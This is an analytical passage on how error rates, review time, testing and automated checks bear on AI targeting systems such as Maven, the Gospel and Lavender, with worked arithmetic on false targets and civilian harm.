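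That calculation assumes a constant error rate, but the rate may rise as the number of targets grows. A command usually begins with the targets it knows best. As it works down the list, the folders contain less information, and a faster pace leaves each reviewer less time per folder.

GZERO Media gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven. Reviewing that many at 20 seconds each would take about 28 person-hours, so four people could finish within one working day. At 30 minutes each, the review would take 2,500 person-hours, or more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts.

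Half an hour might only be enough to compare an old record with a recent image, look at a map and search for a building's name. Twenty seconds is about enough to read the label and see whether the picture is obviously absurd.

A command only needs to give a half-hour check to the targets it will strike, which is feasible even though checking every nomination that way is impossible. The Scarlet Dragon exercises used a targeting cell of about 20 people. Working eight hours each, 20 people could spend half an hour on each of 320 targets a day, close to the average of 340 a day that US forces struck in Iran. This would leave them no time for their other duties, so a real command would need more staff, but the total would be in the tens, not the hundreds.

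Reviewers can also do a quick check first. In the launcher example, looking at all 10,940 entries for 20 seconds each would take about 61 hours. If that removed 95 percent of the false ones, checking the remaining 1,402 for half an hour each would take about 701 hours, compared with 5,470 hours for giving every original entry half an hour. The time saved depends on the quick check removing that many false entries, and someone would have to measure this before relying on it.

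The US military is under pressure to spend less time on each decision. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions per hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Many tactical decisions are smaller than approving a target, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spends on a strike. The objective also doesn't count correct decisions separately from incorrect ones.

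### Fewer errors per strike, more harm in total

Total civilian harm equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike. Better tools can lower the average harm per strike while raising the number of strikes. Suppose an army used to strike 1,000 targets in a campaign, and 5 percent of them were wrong. New software cuts the error rate to 1 percent and makes 13,000 strikes possible. If the army carries out all 13,000, its wrong strikes rise from 50 to 130. At the new error rate, it would make as many wrong strikes as before once it reached 5,000 strikes.

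Israel's wars in Gaza show how much the volume can change. The figures for the first four campaigns come from *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine. The last row uses the army's own count, as given in Ben Daniel's *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026).

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
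| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The daily rate in 2023 was roughly four times that of 2014, so the error rate would have had to fall by about three-quarters to keep the number of wrong targets per day the same. The campaign had passed 22,000 targets by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

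Ben Daniel argues in an opinion essay that this has happened before. He writes that as Israeli bombs became more accurate, more people other than the intended targets were killed, because accuracy made it easier to justify using force. Other things also changed, including the enemy and the political aims, so the two trends alone cannot show that accuracy caused the rise in deaths.

Striking more separate aim points may still reduce harm if better tools replace cruder attacks. Suppose an army that cannot find the launchers in a district shells the whole district and kills 500 civilians. With good detection, it instead strikes 110 points, ten of them wrongly, and kills 60. The Israeli military makes a similar claim about its own systems. In a statement to the Washington Post, which the NZ Herald carried, it said that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage".

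I think the reply holds where the military aim fixes the number of targets.

If the objective is the launchers in one district, finding them more easily doesn't increase their number. This argument is weaker when capacity determines the number of targets, because an army that can find and process more people may decide that more people are worth striking.

Evidence from Gaza points mostly to the second situation. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The shortage of targets therefore put some limit on the bombing. About 48 hours into the 2023 war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. According to Ben Daniel, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000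 and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

Ben Daniel reads this exchange as evidence that AI supplied the missing targets. But Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets", and demanded that buildings be brought down. A defender of the software could argue, though nobody can test it, that without the software the air force would have bombed anyway, knowing less about what it was hitting. The exchange does show that the army's supply of approved targets mattered to the people directing the campaign, so it is hard to treat a faster supply as a purely technical improvement.

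### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, suggests buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. The Israeli military first used it in operations in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day. A senior officer told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that the army could for the first time generate targets faster than it attacked them.

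These figures measure output. A source in the Israeli army's Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people set up in 2019, told +972 Magazine that staff there judged their work by the number of targets they generated. The source said there was no time to look deeply into a target. A former intelligence officer said that a person would go over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

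Classifier precision may also mean very little for some buildings. Of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days of the war, the army described 1,329 as "power targets", which include high-rises and public buildings. A former intelligence official told +972 Magazine that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to make a high-rise a target can do so. If a building counts as a correct target whenever it has some link to Hamas, the base rate approaches 100 percent and almost any list will be correct. The high precision would result from the definition and would not show whether the link justified destroying the building. The public accounts do not establish how many of these high-rises the Gospel suggested.

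The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has shifted the emphasis in its descriptions of the Gospel. In November 2023, its spokesperson said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace" while causing minimal damage to non-combatants. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated 19 October 2026) states that the Gospel only suggests objects that an analyst might research and cannot generate targets on its own. The analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. The two descriptions are compatible if analysts do that work, but the second makes the software sound much less productive.

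### Lavender

Lavender handles data about people. Most of what the public knows about its use in the war comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call that relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

The officers said that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research paper on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The software starts with a small group of confirmed militants and measures how closely everyone else resembles them, using data such as phone locations, payments and family ties. It has no matching group of confirmed civilians, so the training data cannot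 directly show how often the software flags civilians. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the flagged names by hand.

According to the officers, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 percent were correct. The army then let officers act on Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, the system marked some 37,000 people.

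The 90 percent figure measures classifier precision, because the staff sampled only flagged names. If that rate holds for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. If "90 percent accurate" had instead meant a false-positive rate of 10 percent, Lavender would have flagged more than 200,000 civilians, several times the number of people on the list.

A later leak allows a rough estimate of the other measures. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with the Guardian, describes an Israeli intelligence database that lists 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. That is about 2 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. If the database and Lavender used the same definition of a militant, the reported figures would imply a recall of about 70 percent and a false-positive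 rate of about 0.16 percent. That false-positive rate is very low compared with the launcher example, but it would still put thousands of people on the list wrongly.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 90 percent held for the whole list, and sampling error is the smallest of them. If the sample was 300 names, the true figure could plausibly lie between 87 and 93 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

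The definition of a correct result matters more. The investigation describes the sample as testing affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and police, while a senior officer, "B.", spoke of membership in its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged police officer as a correct result.

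The army also changed the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that with a broader definition the machine began to bring up civil defence workers and police. Names that appear only at a lower threshold will usually be less reliable than those that also appear at a higher one, and a sample taken at the higher threshold could not show how reliable they are. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that there was no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

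### The 20-second check

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each alleged junior militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Officers assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The check could catch women listed by mistake, but it would miss the errors that B. said were most common with Lavender, which arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

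At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or about eight days for 300 analysts working eight-hour days. A large intelligence service could have managed the longer review, at least if the list did not change. In earlier wars, officers went through a lengthy process before marking even one commander, so half an hour might not have been enough to establish a person's role, but it would have given an analyst time to ask who was now carrying the phone.

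One officer defended the short check. He said there is no time in war to build a case against every target, so it made sense to save analysts for senior commanders and accept the machine's margin of error for junior militants. This has some logic as a way to allocate scarce staff, but a civilian wrongly marked as a junior militant, and the family in the same house, lose as much as they would if the machine had marked him as a commander.

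### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israeli military rejects most of this account. It says Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of operatives eligible for attack. Under its rules, a person's inclusion in the database cannot be the sole basis for a strike, an analyst must examine each target independently, and a commander must assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

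That last denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture from 2023. +972 Magazine obtained footage in which the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The lecture does not show how officers used the rankings after October 2023.

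The rest of the dispute is largely about whether staff followed the rules. A directive can require an independent examination, but officers under pressure may spend only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. The military says the tools make errors less likely, but its statement gives no error rate with or without them, so outsiders cannot test the claim. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools Israel uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

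The officers' accounts of the timing are also hard to reconcile. They date the approval to rely on Lavender to about two weeks into the war, but one of them, "E.", said mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Nobody has published how many people Israel attacked out of the 37,000 marked, so the estimate of 3,700 covers people wrongly marked, not people wrongly killed.

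By May 2025, the intelligence database listed about 8,900 militants as certainly or probably dead, while Gaza's Health Ministry counted 53,000 dead in total. From these figures, the 2025 investigation calculated that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians. The military did not dispute the findings when the journalists first asked, but three weeks later it told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect. The database omits fighters the army could not name, and counting them would lower the civilian share, while counting bodies missing from the ministry's total could raise it. That total also includes deaths from ground fighting and from strikes that did not involve AI, so it cannot be used to measure Lavender's errors.

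Even a classifier with perfect precision would have prevented only a small part of the harm that the officers describe. They said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks, and often used unguided bombs on these targets to save expensive ones. The military denies setting such limits by category and says that most of its munitions were guided. One officer, "A.", gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose Israel bombed 100 such houses, and Lavender was wrong about ten of the men. The strikes would kill 1,010 civilians, counting the ten in each house and the ten wrongly marked men. With a flawless classifier, ten of those strikes would not have happened and 110 civilians would have been spared, but the other 900 would still have died in strikes on correctly identified targets.

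## Testing a system before it is used

The Israeli army checked several hundred of Lavender's names about two weeks into the war. An army can get this kind of information earlier, while no lives depend on it, by testing a system before officers use it. Testers give the software cases whose correct answers they already know, count its mistakes and estimate how often it will be wrong in future. They can't tell from the count which future outputs will be wrong.

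A test's estimate of accuracy is only as reliable as the answers used to grade the system. If testers take those answers from an old database of buildings, and the software draws on the same database, outdated entries will be counted as correct. Testers may have no reliable answers for a person's role in an armed group. Testing therefore works much better for a system that finds trucks than for one that scores people.

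### How many clean trials are enough

A system that is wrong 2 percent of the time would still complete 100 trials without a mistake about 13 percent of the time, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a system is flawless. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if a system makes no errors in n representative, independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

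The rule takes only a few steps to derive. Call the true error rate p. The chance of a right answer in one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing a clean run satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher error rate would complete n trials without an error less than 5 percent of the time.

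The last column of the table applies each limit to a campaign of 13,000 strikes, about the number in Iran, on the assumption that every error leads to a strike on a wrong target.

| Trials without an error | Error rate is probably below | Wrong strikes this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 13 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

So testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that a system makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000. If the system makes one error, they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. Good systems can also fail this test. A system that errs once in 2,000 cases has half the allowed error rate, yet it has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error.

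Independent trials are hard to obtain. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames of video last 100 seconds and may show only one truck on one road. A system that recognises the truck in the first frame will probably recognise it in most of the others, so the footage is closer to one trial than to 3,000.

Testers also have to specify which error they are counting. A false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would be a good test result, but where real targets are rare, half the entries on the resulting list can still be false.

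### When the conditions change

The rule also requires the trials to be representative, which means testers must draw them from the same mix of situations the system will face in use. War makes this very hard. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of across dusty yellow ground.

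An average score can hide a drop like this. If nine-tenths of the test images came from Afghanistan and one-tenth from the Philippines, the models would score 66 percent overall. A commander in the Philippines who saw only that figure would expect the software to be about twice as accurate as it was there. Adding more Afghan images would make the 66 percent seem more reliable without making it more relevant to the jungle.

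Combat changes the targets as well as the background. In Ukraine the algorithms struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Destroyed tanks are to be expected in a tank war, but a developer who collects pictures of tanks in peacetime will mostly get intact ones.

The enemy can also change the conditions on purpose. The Independent's *We want to use it for everything* (2026) lists decoys, snow and dense foliage among the things known to hinder Maven. A system could complete 3,000 trials without an error on images that include no vehicles under netting, and then miss every vehicle in a brigade that uses netting. The rule of three does not apply here, because it is valid only when nobody is deliberately choosing the hard cases.

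Testers can respond by reporting a separate score for each combination of terrain, season and sensor. This is practical for a system that errs often. About 300 images are enough to measure a 60 percent success rate to within five or six percentage points, so 20 combinations would take 6,000 images. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 in each of the 20 would take 60,000 images, and the system would have to get all of them right. Testers would also still have to guess which 20 combinations to test.

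### Replacing the language model

Past tests don't show how a new model will perform, even if nothing changes on the battlefield. Maven faced this problem in 2026, when it moved from Claude to other models, as Vincent reported. According to CSIS, Palantir describes its software as model-agnostic, meaning that it can run with different language models, but those models may not summarise a set of intelligence reports equally well. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in March 2026 that the leading models have different strengths, which is a good reason to expect them to make different mistakes too.

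A model and its replacement can each answer 95 of 100 test questions correctly but get a different five wrong. Suppose the old model tended to confuse the date of a report with the date of the event it described. Analysts who had learned to look for that error would keep looking for it, while the new model made a different error that nobody expected.

Testers can run the old questions through both models and have an expert study the answers that differ. They also need new questions, because the old ones may mostly cover problems that developers have already fixed.

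Maven's design increases the amount of testing needed. One of its tools, Maven Logic, lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. A function that extracts grid references from reports and one that ranks warehouses by importance can fail in unrelated ways, even if they use the same model. If a headquarters had ten such functions and a choice of four models, it would have 40 combinations to test.

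### What the military measured in Maven

Maven's best-known test results date from 2024, and secondary accounts give different sources for them. Tech Brew attributes its figures to US military testing, while The Independent credits US officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

| Account | Maven's result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Brew | About 60% of objects correctly identified, against about 84% for human analysts | Not stated |
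| Brennan Center | About 60% for a tank, falling to 30% | Good weather, then snow |
| The Independent | Below 30% | Desert such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape |

These three accounts probably describe the same results. In all three, the software identified about six objects in ten under ordinary conditions and three in ten or fewer under bad ones. They differ on whether the figure for ordinary conditions covers tanks or objects in general, and on whether the bad conditions were snow or changing desert. None gives the number of trials.

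It is also unclear whether "correctly identified" means something close to recall or something close to classifier precision. Recall does not measure false alarms, and Maven produced many. Well after US forces began using it to help Ukraine, the software was making ten false detections per square kilometre, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Over an area 30 kilometres by 30, that would be 9,000 false detections. If each square kilometre also held one real tank, and the software found 60 percent of them, only about one detection in 18 would be a tank.

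The same ambiguity may explain a disagreement about Maven's first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports an accuracy of about 80 percent one week into combat trials. According to Kraus, Manson found that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both can be true. For example, if the footage contained 100 people and vehicles, and the software found 80 of them but also mislabeled 120 trees and clouds, it would have found 80 percent of the people and vehicles, but 60 percent of its detections would have been wrong. The two accounts may also describe different deployments.

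Analysts scored 84 percent, so they make mistakes too, but that score is the wrong comparison for most decisions. Because analysts review the software's suggestions, the military needs a score for the two together, which none of the three accounts includes. The combined score could be higher than 84 percent if the software finds things the analyst would miss, or lower if the analyst accepts bad labels.

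Supporters of Maven often point to single cases. In one, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view just before a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. The case shows that the software can detect a person much faster than a tired analyst, which could save lives. But it is only one trial, and the team picked it because the analyst had nearly missed someone.

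No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public. CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023–2024 exercises, but gives no error rate. Computer vision in general has advanced a great deal, so the 60 percent figure should not be read as Maven's accuracy in Iran. Moving the software to new equipment has been harder. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson said target recognition on board drones had not been successful. Developers had adapted Maven's satellite-imagery algorithms to spot Chinese warships, and the adapted algorithms sometimes recognised a destroyer. The effort then ran into late deliveries, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the AI to many kinds of drone.

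### Accreditation and the Pentagon's test office

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government and manages Maven's computer-vision models, started a pilot programme in August 2024 to accredit AI models. The agency's director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, promised a standardised evaluation framework for both traditional computer vision and generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024). He based his argument on positive identification, saying that the country may have to apologise if the model misidentifies an object.

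NGA describes accreditation as an evaluation of how a programme develops and tests its models. This is useful because a developer who tests a model on its training images will get a misleadingly high score. But a good procedure doesn't guarantee a low error rate in a particular place. NGA's models can also run on other organisations' platforms, where the imagery may differ from what the developers used.

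The agency has since opened accreditation to outside companies, which can submit computer-vision models to a 90-day process, according to *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could give companies a commercial advantage, and so a reason to submit to evaluation.

The Pentagon also has an Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), required by Congress, which oversees tests of major weapons and other systems. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group POGO, explains that operational testing checks whether a system will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. For targeting software, that would mean watching ordinary analysts use it on realistic data under time pressure.

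In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. In his memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. The order cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). POGO reports that the order also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in staff expertise.

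Hegseth said the cuts to the Pentagon's test office would save $300 million a year. Two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" and warned that they put oversight of about $74.5 billion in spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025).

The office has since recovered some of its posts. It had 89 authorised civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Staff cuts were not the only reason for the shorter list, but GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee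 testing.

The implications for Maven are less clear. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a formal acquisition programme, which might bring it more scrutiny. The test office's legal duty covers major acquisition programmes, mostly those above certain cost thresholds. GAO asks whether Congress needs to write explicit requirements for other programmes, such as classified ones and those on a faster acquisition track. Much military AI could plausibly fall into those groups.

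Other testing rules are easy to waive. A 2024 White House memorandum called for testing AI used in national security, but it let agencies waive safeguards that would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, as the Brennan Center notes. The centre wants Congress to make testing compulsory before and during use.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The strategy's central claim about risk is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026, "Speed Wins" section). Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

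The strategy requires the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

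Hegseth appears to want to remove delays in testing while keeping the testing itself. Some delays surely should be removed, and an analyst stuck with a two-year-old model may make more mistakes than one with a new model that nobody has fully tested. But the strategy measures success by speed of deployment, cycle time, usage and "mission impact". Officials could define mission impact to include errors, but the strategy does not require them to. A programme manager who fields a model in 25 days will score well on these measures whether or not the model is accurate.

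The 30-day deadline allows more testing than it seems to. If an expert needs 15 minutes to mark an answer, marking 3,000 takes 750 hours, or about four weeks for five experts. The department could do this for its most important uses of a model, but not for every use. A 90-day accreditation would finish about two months after the deadline, so the department would have to choose between waiting and using a model before its tests are finished.

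### Testing in the field

The strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators get the software early and developers fix it within days. The case for this is strong because war changes faster than any laboratory can follow. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. Manson told Bateman that the US team gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. Testing in 2021 could not have replaced this retraining, because the column did not yet exist.

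Operators also find faults that an accuracy score leaves out. In Somalia, Maven judged each video frame separately, so its labels flickered as it recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. Analysts found the flickering so distracting that they quickly stopped using Maven, as Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with a box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

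The best example of field testing is the 18th Airborne Corps' development of the Maven Smart System, which Probasco (2024) studied in *Building the Tech Coalition*. The corps worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match its Scarlet Dragon exercises. A contractor also ran continuous tests, and at times several companies worked on the same task so that the corps could compare them. When changing weather made an algorithm worse, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

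But the corps fired live rounds at practice targets in an exercise, where the organisers could know what and where every target was. In a war, operators don't have that knowledge. They notice the errors that look wrong, such as a cloud labelled as a school bus, but are much less likely to notice a house wrongly labelled as a command post, because a command post can look like any other house. An army that relies on complaints from the field will therefore fix the visible errors first and may leave the most dangerous ones in place.

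The people put at risk by a field test do not decide whether to run it. Somalis had no say in whether the Maven software was ready, and Manson said that the team chose to test it in Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people.

The amount of testing required should depend on where the software will be used. Some US planners told Manson that they would accept more errors in a war at sea than in a city, if civilian ships had been given time to leave the area. That seems right, provided that the ships have left and that the software is not later used in a city on the basis of its old test results.

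Armies can run new software on live or recorded data while nobody acts on its output, which gives them much of the benefit of field testing without the risk. Staff then compare what the software reported with what they later learn. The team that replayed the shepherd video did this on a tiny scale. The method needs good records, and the military has not always kept them. When the Maven team wanted to train an algorithm to find submarines, it discovered that the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission.

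Records of how the software was used matter just as much. A senior US official boasted that AI had helped identify targets for airstrikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars later found that the strikes had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. US Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

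## Automated checks on individual outputs

Besides testing a system before use, an army can have software check each output as it appears. When a military system produces outputs in large volumes, these may be the only checks that reach every one. The imagery agency NGA gets millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth (2025), its director at the time, in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. Checking one million of them by eye, at five seconds each, would take about 174 people a full eight-hour shift.

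### Confidence scores and abstention

A classifier's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that outputs marked 95 percent are correct 95 times in 100. To find out, testers group past outputs by score and count the correct ones in each group. Suppose they do this for two systems that produce the same scores for 1,000 detections:

| Stated confidence | Detections | Correct, calibrated system | Correct, overconfident system |
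|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 150 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 195 |
| 60% | 500 | 300 | 250 |

Under an abstention rule, a system passes an item to a person instead of answering when its confidence is below a set limit. With a limit of 90 percent, each system would release 200 detections. The calibrated system would be wrong on 10 of them and the overconfident system on 50, but the two sets would look identical on the screen.

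The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a command treats a wrong strike as 19 times as bad as a missed launcher, it should strike only when p, the probability that the label is right, is greater than 19 × (1 − p), or above 95 percent. The calculation works only if the score is a real probability.

Language models' confidence scores often don't match how often they are right. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 results in which ranges that models gave with 99 percent confidence contained the true answer only 65 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but the reliability of the scores also depends on the task. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its mistakes on trivia questions but a poor one when it judged whether one sentence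 follows from another. Among the answers it endorsed on the second task, it was more confident in the wrong ones. That task is closer to an analyst's work, which often involves judging whether a report supports a claim.

Testers can correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores, but the correction holds only while conditions stay the same. A calibrated score of 90 percent means odds of nine to one. If an air force destroys nine-tenths of the launchers, the odds that a similar-looking object is a launcher fall to about 0.9 to one, a probability of 47 percent. The screen will still show 90 percent unless someone updates the base rate. Even a perfectly calibrated score for "looks like a barracks" doesn't show whether sailors still live there.

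### Provenance records

A provenance record links each sentence of a summary to a dated source. Software can then check whether the source exists, concerns the same subject and supports the specific claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran these three checks on web research reports by 14 language models. For the leading models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39 to 77 percent of the time. When the team raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

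Developers have since released newer models. An unsupported claim is also not always false, and the grader, itself a language model, used that label even when the page was unclear or did not address the claim. Still, a reader who clicks a link and finds a relevant page could easily trust the claim too soon.

People make the same mistake. The Independent reported that Maven could make 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour and credited Whitworth. In the transcript, Whitworth said that Army leaders were trying to use Maven to meet a "new vision" of units making a thousand decisions in an hour. The citation would pass a check of its link and subject, so a checker has to compare the two sentences to see that the article presented a goal as an existing capability.

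*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision-support system in which every recommendation comes with a justification traceable to its data sources. The engineers, from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, propose testing it partly by counting how many recommendations have a complete chain of evidence. The system is only a design so far.

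Provenance checks catch claims that the model invented or attributed to the wrong source. They also supply the dates that other checks need. However, a claim with complete provenance can still rest on a record that is wrong or outdated. If the source for "naval barracks" is a 2016 report about sailors' dormitories, the citation is accurate, but the claim may be ten years out of date.

### The "machine-generated" label

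NGA's own products carry a much coarser kind of provenance. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Whitworth said in June 2025 that the agency labels AI-generated intelligence "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The label includes a matrix showing which step a machine carried out, such as analysing the image or distributing the product. Software fills in the label from information in the product. The agency would not release the template or its full text.

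Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know when no human had worked on a product, so that they could ask more questions. The label is useful because a reader might otherwise assume an analyst had looked at the image, but it only describes how NGA made the product. A reader could not tell from the details the agency has disclosed whether the building is a barracks, how often the model is wrong in that terrain or how old the underlying facts are.

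The absence of a label could also mislead. A product that an analyst glanced at for 20 seconds no longer counts as untouched by human hands, but it is hardly better checked. If a planner copies the coordinates into a target folder without the label, later readers won't know that a machine produced them. The 2024 strikes in Iraq suggest that records of AI use do not always survive. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, told The Independent that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

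The label is separate from NGA's accreditation of models. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one used in its own part of Maven and one developed by another intelligence organisation. A wrong detection from an accredited model would still carry an accurate label. The agency has since been preparing a wider AI framework that will cover governance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

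### Limits on the age of data

The simplest automated check would block a target from going forward for approval if any essential fact in its folder was last confirmed too long ago. Each fact would carry the date when a source last confirmed it, and the software would compare that date with a set limit. No public account seems to describe such a check in Maven, though it would be easy to build.

Suppose 2 percent of the buildings in a military database change use each year. Among 1,000 entries last confirmed ten years ago, about 183 would be wrong, compared with at most about 20 among 1,000 entries confirmed within the past year. An automated check that blocks targets with old entries would also stop the 817 or so that are still right, so it should send blocked targets for a fresh check instead of deleting them. Rechecking all 1,000 would take 500 hours at half an hour each.

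Vetting and the legal presumption of civilian status both depend on doubt. A limit on the age of the data raises that doubt automatically, even when the label looks certain and everyone is busy. It would have suited a case like Minab, where the data were years old.

An automated check for outdated information fails if the recorded date is wrong. An officer might open an old folder, correct a spelling and save it, and the software might treat the whole folder as current. A new satellite image can confirm that a building is standing, but it should not reset the date on a claim about who uses it. Each fact therefore needs its own date and probably its own age limit, such as minutes for the position of a mobile launcher, months for who occupies a building, and years for the existence of a runway.

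Commanders can also relax the age limit. A headquarters short of targets could extend it from one year to ten, much as Israeli officers said they lowered Lavender's threshold. The software would still apply a limit, but that limit would stop very little.

### Comparing old and new imagery

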